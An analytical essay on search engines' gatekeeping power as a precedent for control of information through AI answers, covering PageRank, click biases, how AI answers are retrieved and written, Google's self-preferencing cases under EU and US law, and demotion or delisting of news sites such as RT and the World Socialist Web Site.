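# The gatekeeping power of search engines as a precedent for control of information through AI answers

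## How search engines and AI answers decide what people see

A search engine takes a typed query and returns a list of web pages ranked by its software. Most people find most pages this way, which makes the company that runs the engine a gatekeeper. A gatekeeper is a company or state body that decides which information reaches people through a channel they depend on. Scholars and regulators have argued about search engines' gatekeeping power for more than 25 years. More recently, AI answers have become a second channel. An AI answer is text that a language model writes in reply to a query. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini write these answers in prose and attach some sources, and Google shows a similar text, the AI Overview, on its own results page, usually above the links. AI answers replace some of the reading and weighing of sources that searchers used to do themselves.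 How much extra power this gives the gatekeeper depends on how search engines and AI answers work.

### From the web to a list of links

Google's guide for site owners divides search into three stages. The first is crawling, in which a program follows links from pages it has already found and downloads the pages they lead to, unless the site's owner has blocked it. The second is indexing, in which software analyses the text, groups near-identical pages and stores a representative page from each group in a database called the index. Google does not promise to index any given page. The third is serving, in which the software finds matching pages and puts them in an order, called the ranking, based on "hundreds of factors" that include the searcher's location, language and device. Demotion moves a page lower in the ranking, where people can still find it by looking further down the results,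 while delisting removes it from the results altogether.

Search engines also decide how to lay out the page. A search for "bicycle repair shops" will probably bring up local listings, and one for "modern bicycle" will probably bring up pictures. Even the top-ranked organic (unpaid) link can appear well down a phone screen.

Matching words cannot by itself sort a million pages that all contain the same words. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, published a remedy in 1998 that treats a link as a vote and gives more weight to votes from pages that attract votes themselves. In the version where all scores add up to 1, the PageRank of a page *p* is

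$$PR(p) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d\sum_{q \to p}\frac{PR(q)}{L(q)}$$

Here *N* is the number of pages, the sum runs over every page *q* that links to *p*, and *L(q)* is the number of links on *q*. The damping factor *d* is usually 0.85. The formula describes an imaginary surfer who follows a random link with probability *d* and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends on it.

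In an example web of three pages, A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. If each page starts with a score of 0.333 and *d* is 0.85, one round of calculation raises C to 0.05 + 0.85 × (0.333/2 + 0.333) = 0.475, leaves A at 0.333 and lowers B to 0.192. Repeating the calculation until the scores settle gives 0.388 for A, 0.215 for B and 0.397 for C. A and B have one incoming link each, but A scores almost twice as much because its link comes from C, which has the highest score and links to no other page. Lowering *d* to 0.5 raises B to 0.256 and reduces A to 0.359, even though the pages haven't changed.

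PageRank soon became one of many ranking signals. *The Politics of Search* (Granka, 2010) puts the number at over 200 and groups the main ones into the words on the page, the links to it and the behaviour of earlier searchers. For example, if the third result draws more clicks than the two above it, the engine may rank it higher.

### Why the order matters

People mostly click the top results. *Learning from User Interactions with Rankings* (2020) describes the three biases that researchers who work with click data usually distinguish. Position bias means that fewer people examine lower results. Item-selection bias means that nobody examines results below some rank. Trust bias means that people assume a top result is relevant because the search engine put it there.

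In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked the eyes of Cornell students who used Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked the first far more. In a second phase, the team secretly swapped the top two results for some students and reversed all ten for others. *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* reports that after the swap, people still clicked mostly on the top link, even when the one below it was more relevant. But when all ten results were reversed, the average position of a clicked link went from 2.66 to 4.03, and clicks per query fell from 0.80 to 0.64. The second phase produced usable eye recordings from only 16 people across its three conditions.

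Later studies found a more limited effect of rank, which influenced where people looked more than how they judged results. In *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the design with 25 German students in 2016. Position still influenced where the students looked, but relevance determined what they clicked. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) reports three experiments in which accurate results drew more clicks at higher ranks, but people did not rate them as more trustworthy there. The European Commission relied on click figures in its case over Google's shopping service, but whether a biased order changes opinions is a separate question that other experiments have tested.

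### How an AI answer comes together

A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. It can answer from that training alone, but most current systems also fetch web pages to base their answers on, a step called retrieval.

The system begins by rewriting the question as several searches, which Google calls "query fan-out". A question about a lawn full of weeds may lead to searches for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". An answer based only on the first search would be quite different from one based only on the second. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, replayed 651 questions about American home internet through the small models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. ChatGPT wrote about four searches per question and put a brand the user had not named into 28% of those searches. When the researchers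 asked the same questions again that day, it wrote almost entirely different searches.

ChatGPT then retrieves pages and selects which to cite. For the average question, it consulted 26 pages and cited three. It cited 44% of the pages that its own search ranked first and 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20. This ranking bears little resemblance to the public one, since 97% of the pages it retrieved were missing from Google's top 50. AI answers therefore still depend on ranking, but users cannot see it. The model can also favor sources by their position. When Chen and Koudas shuffled the same eight sources, ChatGPT's model cited a source in 60% of answers when that source came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model showed no such effect.

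The model then writes an answer, using input that includes the question, the selected passages and usually a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the AI company gives its model and that users normally do not see. Finally, the system attaches citations, but a linked source can fail to support the sentence it is attached to, as *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) points out.

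Training gives a model facts as well as grammar. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o that could choose whether to search. It answered all 249 questions about capitals correctly without searching, but when asked about the cause of death of the boxer Ricky Hatton, which was in the news that week, its answer described him as alive. Training also affects which names appear in answers. In the home-internet study, no cited page supported 46% of the brand mentions that ChatGPT added unprompted. When Chen and Koudas attached randomly assigned brand names to identical product descriptions, and said so in the prompt, one description reached the top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. These studies cover commercial questions and small models. If models treat the names of newspapers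 or political parties the same way, reputations learned in training would affect answers whatever the retrieved pages contained.

### One contested question, step by step

Suppose someone asks whether governments should restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming. The example below uses invented searches and pages to illustrate the steps just described.

| Step | What happens to the question | What the operator can change |
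|---|---|---|
| Links: crawling | The crawler has already fetched pages by climate scientists, farmers' unions and columnists | Which sites it visits and how often |
| Links: indexing | Software keeps some pages and drops others as duplicates or poor quality | The quality bar; delisting |
| Links: ranking | Signals put the stored pages in order | The weight of each signal; demotion |
| Links: layout | The page shows links, perhaps with news or an AI Overview above | What stands above the first link |
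| AI: decision to search | The model searches or answers from training | When it must search; when it must decline |
| AI: rewriting | The question becomes "livestock share of emissions" or "meat tax poor households" | Training and instructions that shape the searches |
| AI: retrieval | A search system ranks pages for each new query | The index, the ranking, a list of blocked sites |
| AI: selection | A few passages reach the model | How many, and in what order |
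| AI: writing | The model gives a verdict or sets out both sides | Training and the system prompt |
| AI: citation | Links appear beside the text | Which sources to show |

Google states that its AI features rely on its core ranking systems and that only indexed pages can appear in them. A site that Google delists therefore disappears from its AI Overviews too.

The writing step has no counterpart in link search, which orders links but doesn't compose an opening sentence. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, put 1,000 debate questions to Google in December 2025 and found that 33.4% of the AI Overviews began with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. The meat question was among the topics on which at least one of the two took a side. Some of the answers later presented both sides. Even so, control over how an answer opens gives an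 operator a kind of influence that it could not get by adjusting PageRank.

### Will the market correct a biased engine?

The classic statement of this worry, *Shaping the web* (2000, reprinted 2007), predates Google's dominance. In it, Introna and Nissenbaum argued that search engines systematically exclude some sites and give prominence to others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. A 1999 study found that no search engine indexed more than 16% of the web and that all of them together covered 42%, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Searching Web Equality*. At Yahoo!, where human editors chose the entries, a submitted page had roughly a one-in-four chance of being listed. Introna and Nissenbaum expected popular and wealthy sites to crowd out the rest, because prominent sites attract more links, which make them more prominent.

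Introna and Nissenbaum also doubted that competition would fix this. Searchers can't see which pages an engine has left out, so they don't know when to switch engines the way customers leave a bad product. And an engine competing for the largest audience has reason to serve majority tastes. The two therefore wanted engines to disclose their ranking rules, under some form of public oversight.

Granka, who worked at Google as well as at Stanford, reassessed the argument ten years later and mostly sided with the market. Granka argued that fully disclosing the ranking rules would help spammers far more than searchers, few of whom would read them, and would let rival engines copy one another until every site had the same rank everywhere. Granka also objected to measuring concentration by total traffic, which shows what most people like, and thought it fairer to look at single queries. Sites compete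 separately for [obama] and [obama health care plan], and different sites win, so together the queries form a "market of markets". As for competition, more than 60% of searchers used more than one engine, and the reversed-results experiments showed that people notice when quality drops.

The last of these points is the most important and the least supported. The students in those experiments had questions with checkable answers, such as the location of New York's tallest mountain, so they could tell when a list had failed them. People searching on the meat question could not, because a list with all the farmers' pages missing would still look fine. Even on the easy questions, noticing a bad list was not enough. *In Google we trust*, by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, including Granka, reported that students given worse rankings looked harder and still did less well. Granka's argument against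 full disclosure is much stronger, and so is the narrower rule Granka proposed instead, that regulators should look for cases where an engine departs from its organic algorithm to promote content for profit.

### A working test for manipulation

That rule is useful because no ranking is neutral. Any method that picks ten pages out of millions has to favour some kinds of page over others. PageRank favours pages that other pages already link to, and Diaz cites one critic, Brandt, who complains that it buries relevant pages because they are unpopular. A formula that favoured obscure pages would put other pages at a disadvantage. Google's links, AI Overview and Gemini also differ in the sources they use, and it would be hard to say which of the three is unbiased. On the debate questions, the links and the AI Overview shared on average about a quarter of their combined sources, and the links and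 Gemini shared about a ninth.

Every ranking favours some sites over others, so favouring a site is not enough to count as manipulation. A more workable definition is a departure from the operator's stated criteria for an undisclosed purpose. Google states that it ranks by quality and relevance and takes no payment for position, so secretly selling the top spot would be manipulation. Demoting a site under a published spam policy would not be, nor would a change to the ranking weights that unintentionally ruined small publishers. For a chatbot, the stated criteria are whatever its company has published about how the model should behave, and a hidden instruction to spare the owner from criticism would be manipulation.

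The definition has weaknesses. "Quality" is vague enough to cover a lot, and purposes usually emerge only through leaks, lawsuits and careless emails. A government that openly orders a delisting passes the test even though it is exercising exactly the control that people fear, so passing doesn't show that an action is harmless. AI answers are also hard to test in practice because they can change from one run to the next. Kirsten and colleagues asked AI search systems the same questions twice, five minutes apart, with yes, no or neither as the possible answers. In the worst case, 27% of the answers changed. One strange reply therefore proves very little, and an accusation needs evidence from many repeated runs.

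Manipulation can be the work of the operator, a state or an outsider. The operator controls every lever in the table. A state can use the same levers through law, licensing or pressure on the operator, or by running a service itself. Outsiders control none of the levers, but they can write pages for the system to pick up. The search engine optimisation industry has done this for decades, as have pranksters known as Google bombers, and a successor industry now offers "generative engine optimization" to anyone who wants a place in AI answers. An outsider's campaign can also meet the test if it promotes a page that the stated criteria would not have promoted and conceals why.

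Much of what the new industry sells does not seem to work. Comparing pages within the same website, Chen and Koudas found no reliable gain from question-and-answer blocks or special markup, though pages whose titles matched the questions people ask drew about 14% more citations. Outsiders can influence answers most on subjects the model learned little about in training. When a cited third-party page named a small software vendor, the odds that ChatGPT would name the vendor too were roughly 40 times higher, compared with about four times higher for the big internet providers. An obscure candidate or a new rumour is presumably closer to the small vendor. Cheap text gives outsiders more opportunity to influence answers. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used a detection tool to check the pages that four AI search engines cited and classed about 16% of them as AI-generated, with the highest share on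 environmental questions. Most of those pages may be filler written to attract advertising, and the detector cannot tell filler from a campaign to influence answers.

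## Google's favouring of its own services

The best-documented case of a search company using its rankings for its own gain concerns price comparison. Comparison shopping services gather offers from online shops so that buyers can find the lowest price, and they need search engines to send them visitors. Google ran both the dominant search engine in Europe and a comparison service of its own. In 2017 the European Commission, which enforces the European Union's competition law, found that Google had illegally used its search engine to promote its comparison service. Lawyers use the term self-preferencing when a search company places its own services more prominently than those of its rivals. This is very nearly the kind of case that Granka wanted regulators to look for.

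### The box and the demotions

The service started poorly. Google launched it in Europe in 2004 as Froogle, when several competitors were already established there, and a 2006 internal document contains the sentence "Froogle simply doesn't work". The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017), the press release on the decision, dates the change of strategy to 2008, when Google began using its general results pages to send visitors to the service.

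Google showed its own comparison results with pictures in a box at or near the top of the page. Rival services could appear only as ordinary blue links. Google's "adjustment algorithms" could demote these links but did not apply to the box. One of these algorithms, Panda, lowers the ranking of sites that it classes as low-quality.

In its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained that the Commission objected to Google applying its demotion criteria only to rivals and showing shoppers a box of relevant products only for its own service. The Commission did not object to the criteria or the box in themselves. This approach avoids the problem that no ranking is neutral, because a regulator only has to show that two similar services went through different procedures because of who owned them, and does not have to decide what a good results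 page for "kettle" looks like.

In 2013 Google stopped showing free product listings in its European results and filled the protected box with advertisements alone.

### What a place on the page was worth

The Commission had to show that a result's position affects its traffic. It reported that the ten results on the first page receive about 95% of all clicks on organic results, with about 35% going to the top result. The first result on the second page receives about 1%. These shares do not separate the effect of position from that of relevance, because the most relevant page is often ranked first. Moving the top result to third place cut its clicks by about half, which is stronger evidence of an effect of position. The Cornell experiment with swapped results also indicated that position itself affects clicks.

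Even the highest-ranked rival comparison shopping service appeared, on average, only on page four of Google's search results. The Commission published the following figures on how traffic changed after the conduct began in each country.

| Country | Conduct began | Growth in traffic to Google's service | Sudden drop at certain rival sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | January 2008 | 45-fold | 85% |
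| Germany | January 2008 | 35-fold | up to 92% |
| France | October 2010 | 19-fold | 80% |
| Netherlands | May 2011 | 29-fold | not given |
| Spain | May 2011 | 17-fold | not given |
| Italy | May 2011 | 14-fold | not given |

The growth figures are less impressive than they look, because they start when the service was doing badly and cover up to nine years, during which a decent product might have grown a good deal without help. The losses are better evidence. They were sudden and followed demotions, and the Commission concluded that other factors could not explain them. It also found that traffic from Google had fallen at almost all competing services, over a significant period, in each of the 13 countries where Google ran the scheme. Some of these services later regained part of the traffic, but never all of it. The "certain" rivals the Commission chose to quote may have been the worst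 hit.

### Why the American inquiry ended differently

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had already examined much the same conduct and took no action against it. It opened its inquiry in June 2011, according to the database Digital Policy Alert, and closed it on 3 January 2013. The *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding Google's Search Practices* (2013) explains why. FTC staff had reviewed more than nine million pages of documents, used investigative powers to question Google executives and measured how design changes affected traffic and clicks.

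The FTC acknowledged that, on shopping queries, Google had moved all but one or two comparison sites off the first page, and that the demoted sites had lost significant traffic, which arguably weakened them as rivals. It wanted to know whether Google had changed its results mainly to shut out competitors or mainly to improve its product.

The FTC decided that Google's main purpose was to improve its search results and that any harm to rivals was incidental. Google usually tested how its own boxes affected search quality, and moved them down when a high position made the page worse for users. Click data suggested that people benefited from the boxes, and competing search engines had adopted many similar designs. Removing comparison sites also made room for shops and other websites, which gave the first page more variety. The FTC was reluctant to second-guess a company's product design when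 the company had plausible reasons backed by ample evidence.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Unless the analysis corrected for position bias, clicks on a box at the top are a poor measure of whether the box was better than the results it displaced. Similar designs at other search engines are also weak evidence, because any engine with its own shopping service has the same motive to promote it. Google's record of demoting its own content is stronger evidence, since a company that cared only about traffic to its own services would have left the boxes where they were.

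The two authorities disagreed mainly about which standard to apply. A standard based on the main purpose of a design change is hard for a regulator to prove, because a change can help users and hurt rivals at the same time, and a company that tests its products carefully will have documents about helping users. The European standard of equal treatment is easier to apply, but it can also prohibit a change that most users would have liked.

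The FTC also investigated allegations by some competing websites that Google had copied their content, passed it off as its own, and threatened to delist them entirely when they protested. A site that depends on Google for visitors can hardly risk ignoring such a threat. Three commissioners found that the evidence supported strong concerns, and Google committed not to do this in future.

### Google's defence in the European courts

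The Commission fined Google €2,424,495,000, based on the comparison service's revenue in the 13 countries. It gave Google 90 days to stop, after which Google's parent company, Alphabet, risked further payments of up to 5% of its average daily worldwide revenue. Google had to use the same processes and methods to position and display rivals' services as it used for its own, but the Commission let Google decide how to do this.

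Google appealed to the EU's General Court and then to the Court of Justice, relying mainly on the argument that had persuaded the FTC. It said that it had introduced grouped product results to improve its search engine, and that improving a product is competition on the merits, which is lawful. It also said that it showed the best results it could produce and could not present other companies' specialised results with the same reliability.

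Google also argued that the Commission was in effect ordering it to share its box. Under the *Bronner* judgment of 1998, EU law requires a dominant company to give competitors access to something it has built for itself only if strict conditions are met, including that the competitors cannot do without it. The Commission had not tried to show that those conditions were met.

In November 2021 the General Court rejected both arguments and upheld the finding on comparison shopping. It annulled the Commission's finding that the conduct had also harmed competition between general search engines, because it considered the reasoning too imprecise to show even a potential effect. It left the fine unchanged.

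The Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal on 10 September 2024. It held that the *Bronner* conditions for refusals of access did not apply, because Google already let rival services onto its results pages and the dispute concerned the discriminatory terms on which they appeared. It also held that a dominant company does not always break the law by favouring its own products. Google's conduct was unlawful in this market because comparison services relied heavily on visitors from Google and could not effectively replace them from other sources, and because users concentrated on the first three to five results and tended to assume that the most visible were the most relevant. These conditions meant that Google's service could succeed for reasons other than its merits.

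Google claimed that it could not show third-party results of equal quality. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, treated this as a question of fact that the General Court had settled and that it could not reopen in an appeal on points of law. It therefore never decided for itself whether shoppers were better off with Google's box. Its ruling also does not ban all self-preferencing. A minor search engine, or a chatbot company with many competitors, could promote its own services without meeting the conditions that decided this case.

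### The 2026 decision

The EU has since adopted the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which makes such cases easier to bring. It imposes fixed duties on companies that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers, a narrower legal use of the word. The Commission designated Alphabet in September 2023, and the duties applied from 7 March 2024. Article 6(5) forbids a designated company from ranking its own services more favourably than similar services from others, and requires it to rank on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions. On 23 July 2026, the Commission found in *Case DMA.100193* (2026) that Google Search did not comply.

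*Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026), an account of the 153-page decision, describes a legal test with three parts. For the test to be met, Google must first offer a service that is distinct from, or additional to, its search engine and that appears in or beside the results. Second, third parties must offer similar services that Google also ranks there. Third, Google must treat its own service better than theirs, whether or not they lose visitors as a result.

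The Commission applied the test to nine services. Six help people buy things, book things or find places: product listings, flights, trains, lodging, local places and Google Maps. The other three are translation, sports information and games.

Whether Google is favouring its own services depends largely on what counts as a separate service, since Google could otherwise describe anything on the results page as a better search result. For shopping and travel, the Commission counted features as separate services if they let people filter and compare competing offers on the results page before buying. For other queries, it counted features that let people do something unrelated to searching the web. For example, someone who types "play solitaire" gets a playable game that Google programmed itself.

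A feature can also count as a separate service because of where its content comes from. The law defines a search engine as a service that searches, in principle, all websites. Google fills its sports panel mostly with data licensed from a particular group of suppliers, so the Commission treated the panel as a separate service. Sports sites such as Kicker.de and flashscore.es, by contrast, get ordinary links. Rijo points out that the same reasoning would apply to any feature built mainly on licensed data.

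The evidence that Google treated its own services better was largely visible on the results page. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) describes Google's services appearing at the top of the page, or with richer images and filters, while similar services from other companies were less prominent. The 2017 complaint about the box was essentially the same, but this time the Commission did not have to prove the effect on other companies' business.

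The Commission found that the breach had lasted 28 months, since March 2024, and fined Google €460 million for it. The rest of the €890 million total was for restrictions on app developers in Google's Play store. The search fine was 0.13% of Alphabet's turnover, and the law allows up to 10%. The accompanying order is probably the greater burden. It gave Google 60 days, until 21 September 2026, to start treating third-party services in its results fairly and without discrimination, and to explain how it would do so. If Google failed to comply, it could face periodic penalties of up to 5% of worldwide turnover.

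The finding does not cover AI Overviews. The Commission noted only that Google had proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to AI Overviews and to AI Mode, its conversational version of search, and that talks would continue. It isn't obvious how the three-part test would apply to these features. An AI Overview draws on Google's general web index, so the argument about licensed sports data does not fit it well, and the Commission would need another reason to call a written answer a separate service. The test also requires similar services on the same results page, and Google does not rank ChatGPT's answer next to its own. Google could also favour its own services in other ways, such as citing its own sites more often than others, which comparing the size of boxes would not reveal.

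### Does equal treatment make search worse?

Google responded to the 2026 decision much as it had to the earlier one. Google's Kent Walker wrote in *Our statement on the European Commission's Search & Play Digital Markets Act* that complying meant removing features that Europeans love, such as instant prices for hotels and flights, and called the result "product degradation". The competition lawyer Thomas Höppner had disputed this argument when Google made it in 2025. He argued that the law does not force Google to remove direct links to hotels or airlines, and that Google chose to remove them to set those businesses against the comparison sites and then blame the law.

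PPC Land (2026) reports that in a survey of 5,000 European consumers cited by Google, 60% said they had to search for longer than before the DMA. It also reports a finding by the technology company Mirai that hotels in the regions under the DMA lost 30% of their clicks and 36% of their direct bookings compared with hotels elsewhere. Both findings indicate that the changes Google made had drawbacks, but neither shows that Google had to make them. In February 2026, Google was preparing to test another design, which would keep the specialised results and give rival services a prominent place among them by default. If that design works, much of the lost quality came from how Google chose to comply.

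Regulators tend to leave this choice to the company because they do not want to design its product, so the company can pick a version that its users dislike. On the day of the decision, industry groups that had pressed for it warned in their *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) that the practical details of compliance were still unresolved.

### Years of delay, and the evidence that ended it

Google began favouring its own comparison shopping service in Germany and the United Kingdom in January 2008. The Commission opened proceedings in November 2010, considered a settlement based on promises from Google in 2013 and 2014, and reached its decision in June 2017. The final judgment came more than 16 years after the conduct began, and the dispute continued after it. In June 2026 Google told a tribunal that it had stopped disadvantaging rival comparison sites after the 2017 decision (Janes, 2026,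 *Google Says Shopping Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse*). A month later the Commission listed shopping among the services that Google was still favouring, this time under the DMA.

The Commission opened the DMA case 18 days after the duties took effect and finished it in 28 months, while the first case took more than six and a half years. The DMA case must have been faster partly because the law spared the Commission from proving dominance and harm to competition, but the Commission also knew from the start what it was looking for. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reported in September on Google's appeal against a separate order, on sharing search data.

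Internal documents helped to prove the first case, but their importance has been overstated. The Froogle memo shows that the product was weak before Google promoted it, which makes its later success look suspicious. However, the FTC read millions of pages and concluded that Google's intentions were mostly good. The Commission also had evidence that did not depend on motives. It analysed 5.2 terabytes of Google results, covering about 1.7 billion searches, which showed where each service had appeared. It also sent questionnaires to several hundred companies and used traffic and financial data to show the effects of a demotion. The Commission proved the departure required by the working test for manipulation, but did not have to prove the purpose.

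Comparison sites were also unusually well placed to complain. They could show how sharply their visitor numbers had fallen and how much money they had lost, and some had enough at stake to stay in court for over a decade. A newspaper that Google demotes has similar records. When a chatbot leaves a political argument out of its answers, there is no loss of visitors to measure and often no particular person or company to complain. To prove that kind of favouring, an investigator would need a large collection of past answers, like the Commission's collection of past results pages, and the company that produced the answers may be the only one that has it.

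## Demotion and removal of news and political content in democracies

Google had money to gain by ranking rival shopping services lower, but when search companies demote or remove news and political pages, they usually give reasons that many people would accept, such as keeping out hoaxes, obeying the law or protecting someone's privacy. People disagree about who should apply those reasons, how consistently they are applied, and whether a site can find out what happened to it.

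### Google's 2017 quality changes

In December 2016, Holocaust denial pages appeared in Google's results. The following April, Google announced changes meant to make this less likely. It estimated that about 0.25% of daily queries were returning offensive or clearly misleading content, and said it had adjusted its ranking signals to show more "authoritative" pages and demote low-quality ones. It did not say which signals it had changed or which sites would rank lower.

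Google also rewrote the guidelines for its raters, a staff of more than 10,000 people who judge samples of search results. The new version gave more examples of pages to mark down, including hoaxes and unsupported conspiracy theories. Google uses the ratings to measure how well its software works and to decide what to improve, not to change the rank of the pages rated. The raters' idea of a conspiracy theory can therefore affect the ranking, but only through rules that apply to every site.

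The World Socialist Web Site, a Trotskyist news site, soon accused Google of political censorship. *Google's new search protocol is restricting access* (Damon and North, 2017) contained estimates by the marketing-data company SEMrush for 13 left-wing and anti-war sites. Google traffic had fallen at all of them, with declines ranging from 19% at The Intercept to 67% at the World Socialist Web Site. Damon and North concluded that Google's raters had blacklisted the sites.

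Estimates of the losses vary by source. Wakabayashi (2017), in The New York Times, used data from another analytics firm, SimilarWeb, which showed the World Socialist Web Site's search traffic falling by 34% from one three-month period to the next. By September, the World Socialist Web Site (2017) reported a fall of 74%. SEMrush had estimated AlterNet's loss at 63%, but AlterNet's own visitor statistics showed 40%, according to Salon's *"Fake news" or free speech* (2017). That loss still amounted to more than a million visitors a month, and AlterNet began asking readers for donations to stay in business.

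There is decent evidence that the World Socialist Web Site dropped in Google's ranking. Its search traffic fell while its other traffic rose by 1%, and the site said that 145 of the 150 search terms that had brought it the most readers in April no longer led to it. Waning interest in socialism would not explain that. The evidence for a campaign against the left is much weaker. The complainants chose the 13 sites themselves and did not compare them with conservative or mainstream ones, and The New York Times did not find equally large falls at all the others it checked. One of the 13, Common Dreams, dated its losses to late May, a month after the announcement. Damon also told Salon that visits from Microsoft's Bing had fallen similarly, which he attributed to Bing copying Google.

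Google told Salon that it had not targeted any site and that politics played no part in its results. This may well be true. The outcome could have been the same without political intent, because a formula that rewards authority will tend to favour large, widely linked newspapers over small dissenting ones. An announced change with that side effect does not count as manipulation under the working test. The World Socialist Web Site nevertheless lost at least a third of its readers from search, and Google never explained why.

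### What Google said about RT and Sputnik

RT (formerly Russia Today) and Sputnik are news outlets owned by the Russian government. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, was asked at a security conference in Halifax, Canada, why Google still classed such sites as news. According to Vice, he replied that Google was working on "deranking those kinds of sites" and added, "It's basically RT and Sputnik." He ruled out a ban, saying he was "strongly not in favour of censorship" but "very strongly in favour of ranking".

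Russia's media regulator, Roskomnadzor, which enforces the state's own controls on search engines, demanded an explanation and threatened retaliation. Google replied in a letter, quoted in Reuters' *Google Tells Russia It Doesn't Discriminate Against Sputnik and RT* (2017), that it did not change its algorithm to re-rank individual websites and that Schmidt had been talking about general efforts to improve search quality.

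Both statements could be true if Google built a general signal knowing that it would catch these two sites. Nobody outside the company could check this because, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Announces It Will De-Rank Russia Today and Sputnik* (2017) pointed out, "de-ranking" has no technical definition. A company that wants to demote a particular outlet can always write a rule about one of the outlet's traits. According to MediaPost's *RT Editor Responds To Claim Google Will De-Rank News Agencies' Content*, RT's editor-in-chief, Margarita Simonyan, replied that Google had told Congress it had found no policy violations by RT. If so, Google had no published rule to cite against RT.

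### The EU orders a delisting

A week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union banned the broadcasting of RT and Sputnik. The regulation also forbade "operators" to "enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute to" the broadcasts. Its examples of distribution channels included cable, satellite and video-sharing platforms but not search engines.

On 4 March, an official at the European Commission (2022) explained by email that the ban required search engines to make sure that no link to the two outlets, and no snippet of their text, appeared in results for users in the EU. The official relied on *Google Spain*, the 2014 judgment that created the "right to be forgotten". The Court of Justice had said there that search engines play a decisive part in spreading content, because they bring it to people who would not otherwise have found it. The official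 reasoned that a search engine that kept listing RT would therefore be helping to broadcast it.

According to Tonight's *EU sanctions demand Google block Russian state media from search results*, the public learned of the email because Google uploaded it to a database of government requests. The email carried a disclaimer that it was an informal position and did not bind the Commission, but Google complied. SISTRIX's *EU Sanctions takes rt.com out of Google search results* found that rt.com disappeared completely from German results between 12 and 13 March, while in the United Kingdom, outside the EU, the site still ranked for more than 34,000 search terms. The Commission did not publish its view that the ban covered search engines until 23 March.

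RT France challenged the ban in the EU's General Court and lost in July 2022 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Grand Chamber of the General Court dismisses RT France's application*, 2022). In *RT France v. Council* (2022), Ó Fathaigh and Voorhoof argued that the court had misapplied European free-speech law. RUSI's *Defending Democracy* notes that lifting the ban depends on both Russia ending its aggression and the outlets ceasing their propaganda against the EU, so the outlets cannot return to search results by improving their journalism alone.

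Delisting worked well on rt.com but less well on the sites that replaced it. *Sanctioned Russian media entities and individuals' content accessible on YouTube* (Nazari, June 2024) lists 18 official or mirror sites of sanctioned outlets that Google still showed to users in the EU. A search for "RT France" produced no mirror on the first page, but Google's search bar suggested "RT France direct", and the top result for that was a mirror. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) extend the ban to any new domain that the outlets control, but point only to incomplete lists kept by national regulators, so search companies have to find the other domains themselves or wait for someone to report them. Google removed 201 sites after a request from Lithuania's regulator, according to 112.ua's *Google has removed over 200 blocked websites of Russian TV channels*.

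The ban now also covers anyone "directly or indirectly responsible" for making the content available to the public, under a court ruling that the Commission added to its guidance in July 2026. The guidance does not mention AI answers, but a chatbot that retrieves an RT article and repeats its claims would probably fit that definition. News media may quote RT in objective reporting, but it is unclear whether a chatbot could rely on the same exception.

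### DuckDuckGo's demotion and its angry users

On 9 March 2022 Gabriel Weinberg, chief executive of DuckDuckGo, a small American search engine that markets itself on privacy, announced on Twitter that it would demote sites associated with Russian disinformation. In a statement printed in Engadget's *DuckDuckGo will demote Russian propaganda in search results*, the company named RT and Sputnik as examples. It compared their disinformation campaigns to the signs that mark a site as spam, and said that "down-ranking is different from censorship".

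Many users disagreed. Conservatives had been moving to DuckDuckGo because they believed its results were unbiased, and *The free speech search engine that never was*, from March 2022, describes their sense of betrayal. The right-wing site Breitbart called the company "Diet Google", according to Pressenza. These users could react because Weinberg had told them about the demotion. A company that discloses a demotion may lose users over it, while one that keeps quiet does not, which is a further problem with relying on competition beyond those Introna and Nissenbaum saw.

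DuckDuckGo has since described its policy differently. It now says on a help page that it does "not go looking for anything Russian in particular" and does not judge whether a story is true. Under its *News Rankings* policy, DuckDuckGo demotes a site only if at least three independent organisations rate its journalistic standards as extremely low and none rates them as even somewhat robust. A demoted site stays in the results and should still come first when someone searches for it by name. This rule is much better than the one in the 2022 statement because an outsider can check most of it, although the company does not name the organisations on that page.

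DuckDuckGo also let researchers measure the effect of demotion. *It's the Algorithm* reports an experiment on 463,024 results pages that the search engine served in early 2023. Every page answered a query about Russia or Ukraine and included a link to at least one of 11 Russian state-controlled sites. The software randomly left some pages unchanged, moved the Russian links down on others, and added warnings or news stories to the rest. People clicked on a Russian site on 5.84% of the unchanged pages and on 2.90% of those with the strongest demotion. Panels that warned about Russian censorship or contradicted Russian claims did not significantly change how often people clicked on those sites.

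People did not leave the page more often when the Russian links were ranked lower, so there was little sign that they missed the links. Demotion can therefore halve a site's clicks on a subject without users objecting, if nobody announces it. The experiment did not measure what people believed afterwards.

### The right to be forgotten

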